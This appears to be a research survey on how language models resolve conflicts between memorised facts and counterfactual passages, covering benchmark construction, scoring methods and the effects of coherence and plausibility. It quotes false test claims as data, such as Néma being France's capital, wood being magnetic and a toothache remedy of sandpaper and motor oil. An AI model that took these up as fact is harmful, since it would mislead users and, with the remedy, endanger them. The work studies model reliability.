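A passage can also support a false claim without stating it. In one version of Fakepedia, a paragraph presents Yahoo as the manufacturer of the system software for Nintendo's Wii U console, and a final sentence states that the iPod Nano has the same manufacturer. The model has to combine these two claims to conclude that Yahoo makes the iPod Nano. If it answers "Apple", it may have relied on memory, or it may have failed to combine them.

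*Context-DPO* (2024) combines writing and editing. For its ConFiQA dataset, a model writes a true passage, and the researchers then replace the answer in it. They do this because a model asked to write in support of a false claim may ignore or contradict the claim. Like other edited passages, the result is useful because it closely matches a true version, but it presumably also contains leftover facts about the old answer.

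Xie and colleagues published their full instructions for generating passages, but Monea and colleagues withheld theirs because others could use them to produce false claims about politicians.

### A recipe, and the faults it lets through

Xie and colleagues read 50 cases in which a model had kept its memory answer despite a new passage. They attributed 34 of them to an ambiguous passage, a claim that defied common sense, or a question that gave away its own answer. All of these items had passed the entailment and consistency checks. The following procedure combines the best parts of the designs above and is meant to avoid such cases.

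1. Ask every model the question several times without a passage, and keep it only if the answers agree. This removes guesses. It does not remove a question like "What sport does EuroBasket 1953 play?", which a model can answer from the wording alone.

2. Choose a counter-answer of the same type that cannot be true alongside the remembered one. Comparing names removes other accepted answers, but it let through "romance film" as the genre of *The Fly*. The resulting passage describes a love story with elements of science fiction and horror, which leaves the memory answer, "science fiction horror film", intact.

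3. Have a model write the passage without telling it whether the answer is true. Ask for reasons, and forbid phrases that express surprise. This improves the tone but does not guarantee a sound argument. The passage on black snow goes on to explain, correctly, why snow looks white.

4. Remove refusals. Su and colleagues deleted every text that contained wording such as "I apologize" or "I can't". A model that avoids the task without apologising will get past this filter, though the next check may catch it.

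5. Use an entailment model to check that the passage supports the claim. This catches passages that wander off the subject, but not bad arguments. One passage that survived defends the claim that selfies are more dangerous than the plague in modern times. Its evidence is that selfies caused 259 deaths between 2011 and 2017, compared with 200 million from the plague in the 14th century.

6. Check separately that the passage contradicts the memory answer. Su and colleagues trained a classifier for this on the data of Xie and colleagues, and it was right on more than 95% of 200 examples that they checked by hand. A check of this kind ought to remove the passage in which EuroBasket 1953 was a basketball tournament that also included a cycling race. It may still miss clues to the old answer. The Fakepedia paragraph on iOS 8 mentions iPhones, iPads and a partnership between Nintendo and Apple.

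7. Write a matching passage for the correct answer, using the same instructions, and test the models on that too. When Luo and colleagues did so, models occasionally refused the task or reported a conflict although the central claim was true. The researchers concluded that their pipeline sometimes introduces false or imprecise details by accident. The false passages probably contain such errors as well, so a model may reject one because of a slip that has nothing to do with the answer.

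8. Read a sample by hand. Three people read 100 of the first Fakepedia paragraphs to see whether each one stated and developed the false fact without supporting the true one, and the score was only 79%. Monea and colleagues then applied automatic filters, for example against paragraphs that never mentioned the false object, and kept 6,090. A new sample of 100 scored 97%. Anyone can judge a paragraph about Nintendo, but a document about chest wounds needs a doctor. Luo and colleagues had the five tested models rate how plausible their documents were, and they acknowledge that subject experts still need to check those ratings.

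## How can a tester tell which source an answer came from?

A model that has no memorized answer to a question can only repeat the counterfactual passage, even if it would answer from memory when it had one.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, a test of 31 open models, small models in two older families, GPT-2 and Pythia, almost never named a book's right author when a sentence in the prompt named the wrong one. This doesn't show that they relied on the sentence instead of memory, because every GPT-2 model and every Pythia model with up to 2.8 billion parameters also named the right author 0% of the time without the false sentence. World capitals made a fairer test, because models with at least 1.4 billion parameters recalled at least 85% of them.

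The small models may still have had some faint knowledge of the authors. Every model gave the right author a higher probability than a random wrong one at least half the time. The researchers take this as a sign of stored knowledge, but guessing would also succeed half the time, so it is weak evidence for a model near that figure.

### What counts as a belief

Researchers often call a model's settled answer its belief, but they set different standards for it. Xie and colleagues accept a single closed-book answer if the model repeats it after seeing its own explanation. This check takes little compute and keeps wrong beliefs as well as right ones. But the repetition is weak evidence of a belief, because the explanation usually contains the answer and a model with no firm memory could copy it from there.

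Sun and colleagues could not use correctness as a standard, because their questions have two or more acceptable answers. Instead, they showed the model each answer and asked in several wordings whether it was correct. Models tend to agree with whatever a user suggests, so a single "yes" is weak evidence. The researchers therefore kept a question only if the model accepted one answer and rejected the alternative every time.

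For some models, few questions meet this standard. From a pool of about 13,670, Sun and colleagues kept 7,250 for GPT-5.2, 6,217 for Qwen2.5-7B and only 177 for OLMo2-7B. OLMo2-7B may have been able to answer some of the excluded questions, since a model that says "yes" to both answers fails regardless of what it knows.

Models did not always give the expected answer later, even on questions that had passed. Mistral-7B chose the expected answer only about 63% of the time when it had to pick from four options using its own knowledge, with a passage that agreed with its supposed belief. Sun and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on the questions that models had answered correctly in this condition, and conflicting passages still lowered the scores.

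Luo and colleagues kept a question only if all five of their models answered it correctly in at least 80% of repeated trials, so every model faced the same questions. This leaves only widely known facts. It also excludes models' wrong beliefs, so the test can't show how a model treats a passage that corrects one.

A model can label statements consistently and still be wrong. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, researchers asked models five times whether each set of statements was factual, counterfactual or fictional. Gemma 4 E2B, a small model from Google, gave the same label all five times for 93.4% of the sets. Its labels were right for only 36.2%, about what guessing would achieve, because it called nearly everything factual. Such a model would probably fail the standard of Sun and colleagues, which requires a model to reject something.

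### Reading the answer

The tester has to decide whether the model's reply matches its memory or the passage. A free reply can contain both answers, so Xie and colleagues used multiple choice. The options were the memory answer, the passage's answer and "Uncertain". This makes scoring easy, but it shows the model the memory answer, which it might not have produced unprompted. It also leaves no option for an answer that matches neither source. A reply of "Uncertain" may mean that the model has no answer or that it has detected a contradiction.

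Text matching lets the model answer freely, so it can give a third answer that is neither correct nor the false one in the passage. In the 31-model test, a program searched the first ten tokens (words or pieces of words) of each reply for an accepted name or the false one. It missed any answer that came after the first ten tokens. The researchers acknowledge that this is a poor test of reasoning models, which normally work through a problem before they answer. A simple search for a name would also count "not London" as "London".

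Comparing log-probabilities avoids the cut-off. The tester calculates the probability the model assigns to each of the two candidate answers as a continuation of the prompt, using logarithms to turn a product of many small probabilities into a sum. The more probable candidate counts as the model's answer, even if the model would have generated something else. The 31-model test used both methods. Their estimates of the share of memory answers had a correlation of about 0.98, but for context answers the correlation was only about 0.73. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to answers that match neither candidate, which the comparison cannot detect. Comparing log-probabilities also requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial providers do not offer in full.

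A judging model can handle long, free-form replies, but facts it has memorized may affect its verdicts. Sun and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human ones on 50 replies, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Kappa was 0.79 between GPT-4o and the humans, and 0.90 among the humans.

One disagreement concerned a question about whether a toothache can be treated at home. The reference answer was "Yes", and the passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The tested model repeated this advice, which was the correct response because the test measured whether it followed the passage. GPT-4o marked the reply incorrect because the advice was wrong and dangerous. Such grading errors make a model seem to follow false passages less often than it does.

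### What the memorization ratio hides

The memorization ratio leaves out every reply that matches neither source, so two models can have the same ratio and behave quite differently. Xie and colleagues tested models on the true-or-false questions of StrategyQA, with one passage supporting the memory answer and two opposing it. They published the ratios and the shares of "Uncertain" replies separately. Combining them gives the shares of all replies:

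| Model | Memorization ratio | Uncertain | Memory answers | Context answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM2 | 52.9% | 49.0% | 27.0% | 24.0% |
| Vicuna-33B | 52.0% | 1.9% | 51.0% | 47.1% |

The ratios for Vicuna-33B and PaLM2 differ by less than one point, but Vicuna-33B gave its memory answer almost twice as often as PaLM2 did. PaLM2 did not choose an answer on nearly half the questions, which is arguably the better response to contradictory evidence.

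The ratio of memory answers to memory and context answers combined can rise even while memory answers become rarer. Xie and colleagues gave Llama2-7B a passage supporting each answer, then added irrelevant passages. With one irrelevant passage, the model gave the memory answer 63.5% of the time and the context answer 33.6%, a ratio of 65.4%. With three, the shares fell to 58.9% and 27.8%, but the ratio rose to 67.9%. It rose because irrelevant answers increased from 2.6% to 13.1%, mostly at the expense of context answers, not because the model relied more on memory.

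### Measuring changes in probability

A passage may also weaken a memory answer without displacing it. If it lowers the probability of "Paris" from 90% to 60%, the model's most probable answer is still Paris and the ratio does not change. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed two scores that register such changes. The persuasion score describes one context:

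ψ(c, q(e)) = Σₐ p(a | c, q(e)) × log [p(a | c, q(e)) / p(a | q(e))]

Here e is the entity, such as the Kingdom of France, and q is a question template, such as "What is the capital of …?" The completed question is q(e), the context is c, and the sum runs over all possible answers a. The term p(a | c, q(e)) is the probability of a when the model sees c, and p(a | q(e)) is that probability averaged over the possible contexts. The logarithm is natural, so the score is in nats. A score of 0 means that the context leaves every answer's probability at its average.

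The susceptibility score describes the question, and so how easily contexts in general can move the model's answer to it:

χ(q(e)) = Σ꜀ p(c) × ψ(c, q(e))

This is the average of the persuasion scores, with each context weighted by its probability, p(c).

Suppose that Paris and Néma are the only possible answers and that there are two equally likely passages. With the passage for Paris, the model gives Paris a probability of 0.9 and Néma 0.1. With the passage for Néma, it gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The averages are 0.75 and 0.25, so:

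- persuasion of the Paris passage = 0.9 × log(0.9/0.75) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.25) = 0.072
- persuasion of the Néma passage = 0.6 × log(0.6/0.75) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.25) = 0.054
- susceptibility = 0.5 × 0.072 + 0.5 × 0.054 = 0.063

With two answers, susceptibility cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, so context has little influence on this model's answers. Paris is still its top answer after the Néma passage, so a tester who recorded only the top answer would conclude that the passage had no effect.

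In this example the Paris passage has the higher persuasion score, although it supports what the model already favoured. The score measures the size of a change but not its direction, as Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Persuasive is Your Context?* Their targeted persuasion score measures movement towards a chosen answer. The simplest version is the answer's probability with the context minus its probability without it. If the model gave Néma a probability of 0.2 without a passage, the Néma passage would score +0.2 and the Paris passage −0.1. When Nguyen and colleagues tried this on 500 questions about official languages, some false statements scored highly even though the model's top answer did not match them.

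Du and colleagues' scores agree only partly with simpler measures. They tested a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters on 122 topics. With open questions, contexts whose answer the model adopted had significantly higher persuasion scores on 59% of the topics. With yes-or-no questions, this was true for only 34%, which surprised the researchers. Susceptibility was somewhat related to memory. On 73 of the 122 topics, the model was significantly less susceptible to context on open questions about real entities than about invented ones, which it could not have memorized.

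Du and colleagues calculated the scores from the probabilities of the next token only, because estimating the probabilities of whole answers would have taken too much computation. If the memory answer and the context answer begin with the same token, the scores may not reflect a switch between them. The scores also depend on which contexts the tester samples, so a susceptibility of 0.063 in one experiment is not comparable with the same figure in another.

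### When the judge produces the effect

These probability scores are of little use when a model has to write several sentences that convey several facts. The main experiment in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* gave nine open models such a task. Each model received sets of one to nine facts about local Czech and Slovak matters, in a fixed format of subject, relation and object, and had to turn each set into natural sentences. The researchers made counterfactual versions by swapping in other real names, dates and places of the same type, and fictional versions by using invented ones. A judging model scored each text from 1 to 5 for faithfulness to the facts supplied.

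The researchers expected models to make more mistakes with facts that contradicted their memory. With Kimi K3 as the judge, the factual texts averaged 4.49, the fictional ones 4.46 and the counterfactual ones 4.44, a penalty of 0.049 points for counterfactual input. With DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview judging the same texts, the penalty was 0.177, more than three times as large. DeepSeek's scores alone would have supported the claim that models resist input that contradicts their memory.

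The researchers trusted Kimi K3 more than DeepSeek because it agreed more closely with people. On 108 texts that they had not used to refine the judging instructions, Kimi K3's weighted kappa (a measure of agreement that penalises large disagreements more than small ones) was 0.711, compared with 0.350 for DeepSeek. Claude Opus 5 scored higher, at 0.755, but was too expensive to use on the full set.

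Kimi K3 also favored factual texts. On the 648 texts that people had scored too, its scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for factual texts but only 0.16 for counterfactual ones. That difference is almost four times the penalty found in its scores. It can't simply be subtracted, because the researchers chose the sample to balance high and low scores, but it is large enough to account for the whole penalty.

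Memory sometimes interfered, even though the average effect was small. Llama 4 Scout was given 2013 as the date of the Battle of White Mountain but wrote 1620, the true date. Some of the counterfactual facts probably didn't contradict anything the models had memorised. The researchers had chosen local facts because models were less likely to have memorised them, and even the best model classified only 54.2% of the sets correctly, where guessing would give about 33%. But missing knowledge can't fully explain the small effect, because the largest models recognised the most facts and had the smallest penalty. Those models also scored above 4.9 on everything, though, so their scores had little room to differ.

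### What to report

A memorization ratio should be reported with the number of questions on which each model passed the belief check and the standard used for passing, since a ratio based on 177 questions is hard to compare with one based on 7,250. The report should also give the exact wording of the prompt, preferably with results for a second wording. In the 31-model test, rewording the question changed one model's share of memory answers by 95 percentage points.

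The answer format determines which replies are possible, so readers need to know whether the model could decline or give an answer that matched neither its memory nor the passage. Counts of memory, context, uncertain and other answers let readers calculate the ratio and see how many answers it leaves out.

If a model did the judging, the report should name it and compare its scores with human scores separately for conflicting and ordinary passages, because an overall figure can hide a bias towards one type. DeepSeek was within one point of the human score on 80.9% of the texts used to refine its instructions, so a tester would have had little reason to doubt the penalty it found.

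## Do models follow new passages more readily than edited ones?

Xie and colleagues found that models follow new passages more readily than edited ones. They gave models a single conflicting passage as evidence, either one they had edited or one that ChatGPT had written from scratch. Models tended to keep their memory answer when the passage was edited, as the fine-tuned readers of 2021 often had, but usually switched to the context answer when it was new.

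The size of the difference is uncertain, because the paper's text describes the edited result only as a tendency and gives no percentages. In a related test, models received two generated passages supporting the same context answer. The memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7% for ChatGPT and 8.9% for GPT-4. On StrategyQA, which has true-or-false questions, the ratio was 44.9% for Vicuna-7B. That model never replied "Uncertain", so it gave its memory answer nearly half the time. Guessing would produce about the same figure, so Vicuna-7B may have made little use of either the passages or its memory.

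When a model switched to the context answer, it usually gave that answer a much higher probability than the alternatives. The researchers examined 1,000 cases in which Llama2-7B gave the context answer after a single generated passage. In 91.3% of them, the model assigned that answer at least 95% of the probability shared among the three options.

### The Washington Monument in London

Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence. In their example, the question is what the capital of the USA is, and the edited evidence gives London as the capital and the Washington Monument as one of its landmarks. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The researchers suggest that the monument and the mention of the USA are still strongly associated with the original answer, which makes the model less likely to answer "London."

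This is plausible, but the example has two faults. The monument doesn't belong in London, so the passage is incoherent. The monument is also associated with Washington, and its name includes the word, so it could push a model towards answering "Washington" even if the incoherence had no effect.

The edited and generated passages also differed in ways unrelated to coherence. Xie and colleagues made the edited ones by taking the tested model's explanation of its own answer and replacing the answer's name. The rest of the text therefore consisted of details that the model itself had associated with the original answer. An edited encyclopedia article would probably contain fewer such details, so this may be an unusually hard test for edited text.

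The researchers describe an entailment check for the explanations and the generated passages, but not for the edited explanations. Ratings by Longpre and colleagues showed that an edited passage does not always support its new answer. If some of the edited explanations had the same fault, a model that did not give the context answer for those was reading them correctly.

The edited and generated passages may also have covered different questions. The edits replaced the correct answer wherever it appeared in the model's explanation. An explanation of a wrong answer usually doesn't contain the correct one, so the edited passages probably came mostly from questions that the model had answered correctly. The generated passages also covered questions that the model had answered wrongly, and for those questions they supported the correct answer. Models may give up a wrong answer more easily than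 a correct one.

Finally, a generated passage tends to repeat its claim. Four of the five sentences in the passage about Néma call the town the capital, whereas the London example names its capital once. Another result from Xie and colleagues suggests that this elaboration matters. When ChatGPT saw a generated passage alongside its own explanation, it chose the passage's answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 18.8% when the researchers replaced the passage with a bare statement of the same answer. Incoherence can't explain the drop, because a bare statement has no details that don't fit.

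### One false sentence or a whole paragraph

A single false sentence can still be very effective when nothing contradicts it. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared a false sentence with a coherent false paragraph. Its dataset, ParaConflict, covers six kinds of fact: capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, company founders and company headquarters. The sentence might give the wrong capital for a country, while the paragraph adds invented evidence for the same kind of claim. The table shows how often three models still gave the true answer.

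| Model | No conflict | One false sentence | Coherent false paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Llama2-7B | 82.5% | 25.9% | 0.2% |
| Llama3-8B | 78.7% | 11.0% | 0.4% |

The paragraph almost eliminated true answers, but the sentence alone caused most of the drop, accounting for about 67 of the 78 points that Gemma-2B lost. The sentence was least effective with Llama2-7B on book authors, where the model still gave the true answer 47.0% of the time, compared with 0% with the paragraph.

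Li and colleagues call the single sentence a "substitution" conflict, a term others use for edited passages. But "The capital of Poland is London" has none of the leftover facts, such as Polish landmarks, that an edited passage can contain. Comparing it with a paragraph therefore tests the effect of elaboration, not the effect of removing contradictions. The strong effect of the bare sentence also suggests that models will repeat a false answer without a convincing story to support it. If so, leftover facts may be the reason models follow edited passages less readily. The comparison is only suggestive, because Li and colleagues tested small base models, which have not been trained to act as assistants, while Xie and colleagues mainly tested assistants.

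The prompt may also have encouraged copying. After the false sentence, it repeats the opening words, "The name of the capital city of", for the model to complete. A model can give the false answer by continuing the pattern, even if the claim hasn't displaced its memory.

Li and colleagues found that the effect of a false paragraph was harder to undo than that of a false sentence. When they told the models to answer only from memory, Llama3-8B's share of true answers rose from 11.0% to 70.1% after a false sentence, but only from 0.4% to 3.7% after a false paragraph.

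### The same comparison in 31 models

*Memory vs. Context?* repeated the comparison in September 2026, using the ParaConflict questions and 31 open models. Paragraphs of about 120 tokens produced a higher share of context answers than the single sentence did in every model. The increase ranged from 1 to 57 percentage points, with a median of 19. The table gives some examples.

| Model | Context answers after one false sentence | Context answers after a coherent paragraph |
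|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 94% | 95% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 76% | 93% |
| Qwen3-Base-0.6B | 89% | 95% |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 39% | 97% |
| Qwen3-32B | 48% | 94% |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 8B | 44% | 76% |

When given the paragraph, 27 of the 31 models gave the context answer at least 90% of the time, so a model's gain depended mostly on how often it had already followed the sentence. GPT-2 medium gained almost nothing because it had little room to improve and few memorized answers to give up. The main exceptions were the three Ministral-3 Instruct models, none of which exceeded 76% even with the paragraph.

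Larger models generally gave more memory answers after the false sentence. The rank correlation between size and memory answers was 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that a larger model always gives more. This is partly because larger models store more facts. Without any conflict, the smallest Pythia model answered 13% of the questions correctly and the largest 53%.

Model size mattered much less when the context was a paragraph than when it was a single sentence. In the Qwen3-Base family, the share of context answers after one sentence fell from 89% in the smallest model to 40% in the largest, but after a paragraph it was between 95% and 97% in all five models. This is evidence against the idea that larger models rely more on memory in general. In this family, at least, they did so mainly when the context was a bare assertion without supporting text.

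### Text about plant cells can have a similar effect

The researchers then tested whether the extra text had to support the claim. They inserted a paragraph about plant-cell biology between the false sentence and the question, and compared the probabilities of the true capital and the false one. In Pythia-2.8B, 128 tokens of biology increased the share of context answers from 29% to 93%, so a coherent argument for the false capital could have done better by at most 7 percentage points.

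The position of the biology text mattered. When the researchers put it before the false sentence, which then came immediately before the question, Pythia-2.8B gave the context answer only 40.7% of the time, although one might expect a model to rely more on a claim it has just read. The kind of text mattered too. In Pythia-12B, biology text raised the share of context answers from 51% to 62%, while a list of true statements about other countries' capitals lowered it to 31%.

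The effect of unrelated text varied in other families. It increased context answers by 22.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Reasoning model, but reduced them by 38.8 points in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Base model and by 28.2 points in Qwen3-4B. The coherent paragraph increased context answers in all 31 models. Length alone therefore can't explain the paragraph's effect across families, although it might explain much of the effect in Pythia.

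Repetition is harder to rule out. In a further test on capitals, the researchers stated the false claim twice before asking the question. The second copy added no evidence, yet it brought every Pythia model to between 85% and 97% context answers. Further copies made little difference. The test covered only Pythia, so the gains in Qwen3 and Ministral-3 may still have come from the paragraph's supporting details rather than from repeated mentions of the false answer.

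Pythia's context answers may not reflect acceptance of the claim. The researchers changed the sentence to a denial, such as "The capital of Poland is not London". With the biology text in between, Pythia-2.8B still preferred the named city to the true capital in 64% of cases, even though the prompt ruled that city out. The model most likely favored the name because it had just appeared in the prompt. Tests of this kind need a denial as a control to distinguish copying a name from accepting a claim.

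### Changing the question can matter more than changing the passage

The wording of the question had an even larger effect than the paragraph. After the prompt stated a false capital, Qwen3-14B never gave its memory answer when the researchers used a plain question-and-answer format. When they instead asked it to complete "Of course, the capital of [country] is", it gave its memory answer 95.0% of the time. Removing "Of course" reduced this to 71.0%. Perhaps the phrase suggests that the answer is common knowledge.

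*Memory vs. Context?* gives the largest effect as 80 points in its abstract and 95 in its results. The lower figure matches an experiment on Pythia alone, and the higher one comes from all 31 models. Even 80 points is more than the largest gain from a coherent paragraph, which was 57. The wording tests used only the single false sentence, so they don't show whether "Of course" would also overcome a paragraph. In their single-passage tests, Xie and colleagues told models to use the given information "and your knowledge", so answering from memory was reasonable.

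Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant or a reasoning model, had no consistent effect either. On average, it reduced memory answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and increased them by 20.9 points in Ministral-3 Instruct. The effects were larger on book authors, where it reduced memory answers by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B and increased them by 61.6 points in the 8-billion-parameter Ministral-3 Instruct model.

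Yu, Merullo and Pavlick had earlier found that models answer from memory more often for countries that appear frequently in training text. The replication confirmed this in 17 of the 31 models, using a country's frequency in general text as a stand-in for its frequency in training. In Pythia-12B, the share of answers from memory rose from 10.9% for the least mentioned tenth of countries to 74.5% for the most mentioned tenth. Some of that rise may occur because the model has not learned the capitals of obscure countries.

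Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B showed no such pattern. The researchers suggest that models trained on far more text may store even rare facts firmly, or that the frequency estimate doesn't suit these models. For Qwen3-14B, the explanation may be simpler. In that test, it gave its memory answer less than 3% of the time for every group of countries, so frequency could make almost no difference. The test used the plain question-and-answer format, and the pattern might appear with a different wording.

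### Edited text without the leftovers

Edited passages can be kept free of contradictions. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced all the names, numbers and dates in the introductions to 100 Wikipedia articles but kept the surrounding sentences. They turned each article into a template with slots for these details. Linked details had to change together, so that the name for a country's people still matched the country. If a text said that fourteen casualties included nine injured and five dead, the new figures had to add up too. Other rules kept events in order and prevented impossible lifespans for historical figures, such as 800 years.

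This took far more work than swapping one name. A language model drafted the templates, rules and questions, and 15 people checked them, spending about two hours on each document. They had to correct almost half of the questions and answers. The process produced 1,200 questions about the original articles, each with ten fictitious versions.

A question and its fictitious versions share one template, so the comparison avoids a flaw that Tighidet and colleagues identify in CofCa, an earlier benchmark. CofCa used different passages and questions for factual and fictitious text, so its results could be due to a difference in difficulty. The same objection applies to any comparison of edited and generated passages that uses different questions for each.

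All nine models in the study did worse on the fictitious texts than on the originals, even with the leftovers removed. On reasoning questions whose answers changed with the names and numbers, accuracy fell by 6.5 to 8.1 points. The original answer made up only 1.0% to 3.2% of the errors on these questions, so repeating memorized answers explains little of the drop.

The fictitious texts don't contradict memory in the usual way, because a model has no remembered facts about an invented space programme with invented dates. The test measures how much familiar names help a model to reason, and only indirectly whether the model relies on its memory rather than the passage.

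In a second experiment, which comes closer to an ordinary conflict, the researchers replaced a random subset of the details and left the rest factual. Accuracy fell as the proportion of replaced details approached half, then partly recovered as the text became wholly fictitious. If unfamiliar details were the only problem, accuracy should have kept falling. Mixing familiar and invented details seems to cause extra trouble, which fits the idea that leftover factual details matter. But the experiment measured accuracy, not how often models answered from memory. A model confused by a half-changed text might instead have given an answer found in neither the text nor its memory.

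### How to isolate coherence

In these studies, models follow a newly written paragraph more often than either an edited version of their own explanation or a single false sentence. An experimenter who tests only edited passages or single sentences will therefore probably underestimate how readily a model accepts false text. Coherence may be part of the reason, but none of the comparisons separates its effect from those of length, repetition and reminders of the old answer.

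A better experiment would edit one passage in several ways. For the question about the capital of the USA, each version would begin with the same false claim about London and differ only in the landmark:

| Version | Landmark named in the passage | Does it fit London? | Does it point to Washington? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edit | Washington Monument | No | Yes |
| Unrelated mismatch | Eiffel Tower | No | No |
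| Coherent edit | Tower Bridge | Yes | No |

If a model keeps answering "Washington" with the first version but accepts London equally often with the other two, the reminder of Washington would be the cause, since the Eiffel Tower fits London just as badly as the Washington Monument does. If the model rejects London equally often whether the passage mentions the Washington Monument or the Eiffel Tower, incoherence would be the better explanation. A result in between would suggest that both matter.

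The experimenter should keep the length, the number of mentions of London and the sentence order the same in every version, and apply the same entailment check to each. A model other than the one being tested should write the original text, so that the details are not the tested model's own reasons for its answer. The experimenter also needs at least two wordings of the question, because wording changed the results for Qwen3-14B so much.

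The same three landmarks could then go into a passage that a model has generated for London. If coherence explains the advantage of generated passages, adding the Eiffel Tower should remove much of that advantage, and models should follow an edited passage with Tower Bridge about as readily as a generated one. If models still follow generated passages more readily when both contain the same landmark, something else must be the cause, perhaps the passages' style or the reasons they give.

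## What makes a model accept or reject a conflicting passage?

A false passage can be coherent without being plausible, like the one that makes Néma the capital of France.

Coherence may be one reason why models follow generated passages more readily than edited ones, but its effect is hard to isolate. Luo and colleagues tried to measure coherence by having models score whether each document held together and gave a mechanism for its claim. Nearly every document got the top score, so the scores couldn't explain why models treated some documents differently. The documents varied more in plausibility, and there is much more evidence about its effect.

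### Plausible claims attract fewer warnings

The five models in the study rated the plausibility of each encyclopedia-style document from 0 (scientifically impossible) to 3 (agrees with established knowledge). Luo and colleagues averaged the ratings and compared them with how the models behaved when a user asked for help with a task based on the document, such as updating an emergency department's protocol for chest wounds.

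The share of replies that flagged a conflict fell from nearly all for the least plausible documents to about 25% for the most plausible, while compliance rose from about 80% to nearly all. Compliance means producing the text the user asked for, even if the reply also corrects the false claim, so it doesn't measure belief. Almost all of the rise in compliance came from Claude Sonnet 5, which refused more often when the claim was implausible. The other four models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro) complied at every level. Flagging fell in all five models, so it is better evidence that plausibility matters.

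The plausibility ratings overlap with the behaviour they are supposed to explain. All five models had reliably answered the questions correctly without a document. A model that then gave a false document the top rating had either been persuaded by it or not checked it against its memory, and either would also explain why the model didn't flag a conflict. The overlap is only partial, because models sometimes rated a document as fully plausible and still flagged a conflict when asked to use it.

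A tester can also vary plausibility on purpose. Sun and colleagues did this in their experiment with GPT-5.2, which had trouble following implausible passages even when told to rely only on them.

### Absurd claims are the easiest to resist

Luo and colleagues also gave the five models multiple-choice questions, each with a false passage. The models usually adopted the passage's answer on every set of questions except FaithEval, whose passages support claims such as "wood is magnetic". They adopted answers from the false psychology documents most often and flagged those documents least. The samples were small, with at most 25 questions each from FaithEval and psychology.

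In FaithEval (2024), Ming and colleagues told 18 models to answer "using only the information provided in the context". Without a passage, GPT-4o answered 96.3% of the science questions correctly. With a counterfactual passage, it gave the passage's answer only 47.5% of the time. People found the intended answer in 95% of a sample of the passages, so the passages were not hard to understand.

Ming and colleagues treat this as a failure because the model had clear instructions to follow the passage. But a user who had accidentally retrieved a page claiming that wood is magnetic might prefer the model to ignore it. Either way, the result is an exception to the general finding that models readily accept a single coherent passage.

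Absurdity may not be the only reason models reject a passage. FaithEval uses school science, which models have learned very well, and a passage that contradicts it may be less likely to change their answers than one that contradicts a finding in psychology. The filter that Luo and colleagues used does not remove this difference, because a model passes whether it answers correctly four times out of five or every time.

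### Small errors and large ones

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied the size of the error while keeping the question the same. They collected 1,294 questions with documents that answered them, including drug reference pages, news reports, Wikipedia articles and tables of Olympic records. They multiplied doses and other quantities by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. Changes to names ranged from slight to comical, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

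The further the document's answer was from the truth, the less often models adopted it. Abbas and colleagues found the same tendency when they moved dates by two centuries instead of a few years. The size of the effect varied by model. For changes of the same size, Claude Opus followed the wrong document 30% less often than GPT-4o.

The table covers cases in which the model's memory was right and the document was wrong, and it combines errors of all sizes. The models date from 2024, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

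| Model | Document's answer | Memory answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 16.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 6.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 13.7% |

When the document was right and its memory was wrong, Claude Opus gave the document's answer 90.1% of the time, about as often as GPT-4o (90.3%), so its low figure did not come from ignoring documents.

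Individual cases do not always follow the trend. Asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug for agitation, GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. The correct answer in the document was 30 mg. GPT-4o accepted 30 mg and a false 45 mg, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg. It therefore accepted 45 mg but rejected 12 mg, which is closer to its original answer.

A model that rejects an absurd answer in a document does not always return to its answer from memory. From memory, GPT-4o gave Kharkiv as the birthplace of a man named Ivan Rybovalov. His document originally named Simferopol, which the researchers changed to "Simpsonsopolis". Given the altered document, GPT-4o answered "Simferopol", the correct city, which it probably inferred from the distorted name or the surrounding text. When the document instead named Sevastopol, a real city, GPT-4o accepted it.

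Other things besides plausibility also change with the size of the error. Wu and colleagues put the new answer into an existing document, so a tenfold dose may clash with other details on the page as well as with the model's prior knowledge about drugs. A slight change to a name produces another real name, while the larger changes produce invented ones. Incoherence or unfamiliar words could therefore explain part of the trend.

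### How sure the model was beforehand

One model can accept a passage that another rejects because their memories differ in strength. Wu and colleagues estimated a model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the words of its answer when it saw no document. The more confident the model was, the less often it adopted the document's answer. For each 10-percentage-point increase in confidence, the model adopted the document's answer 4.5 points less often on the question set with the strongest effect, and about 1 point less often on the set with the weakest.

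Wu and colleagues corrected some of the errors by comparing the model's confidence in its answers with and without the document. They ranked each answer's confidence against that of other answers of the same kind and kept whichever answer ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but when the document was correct, the model kept its own wrong answer more often, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%.

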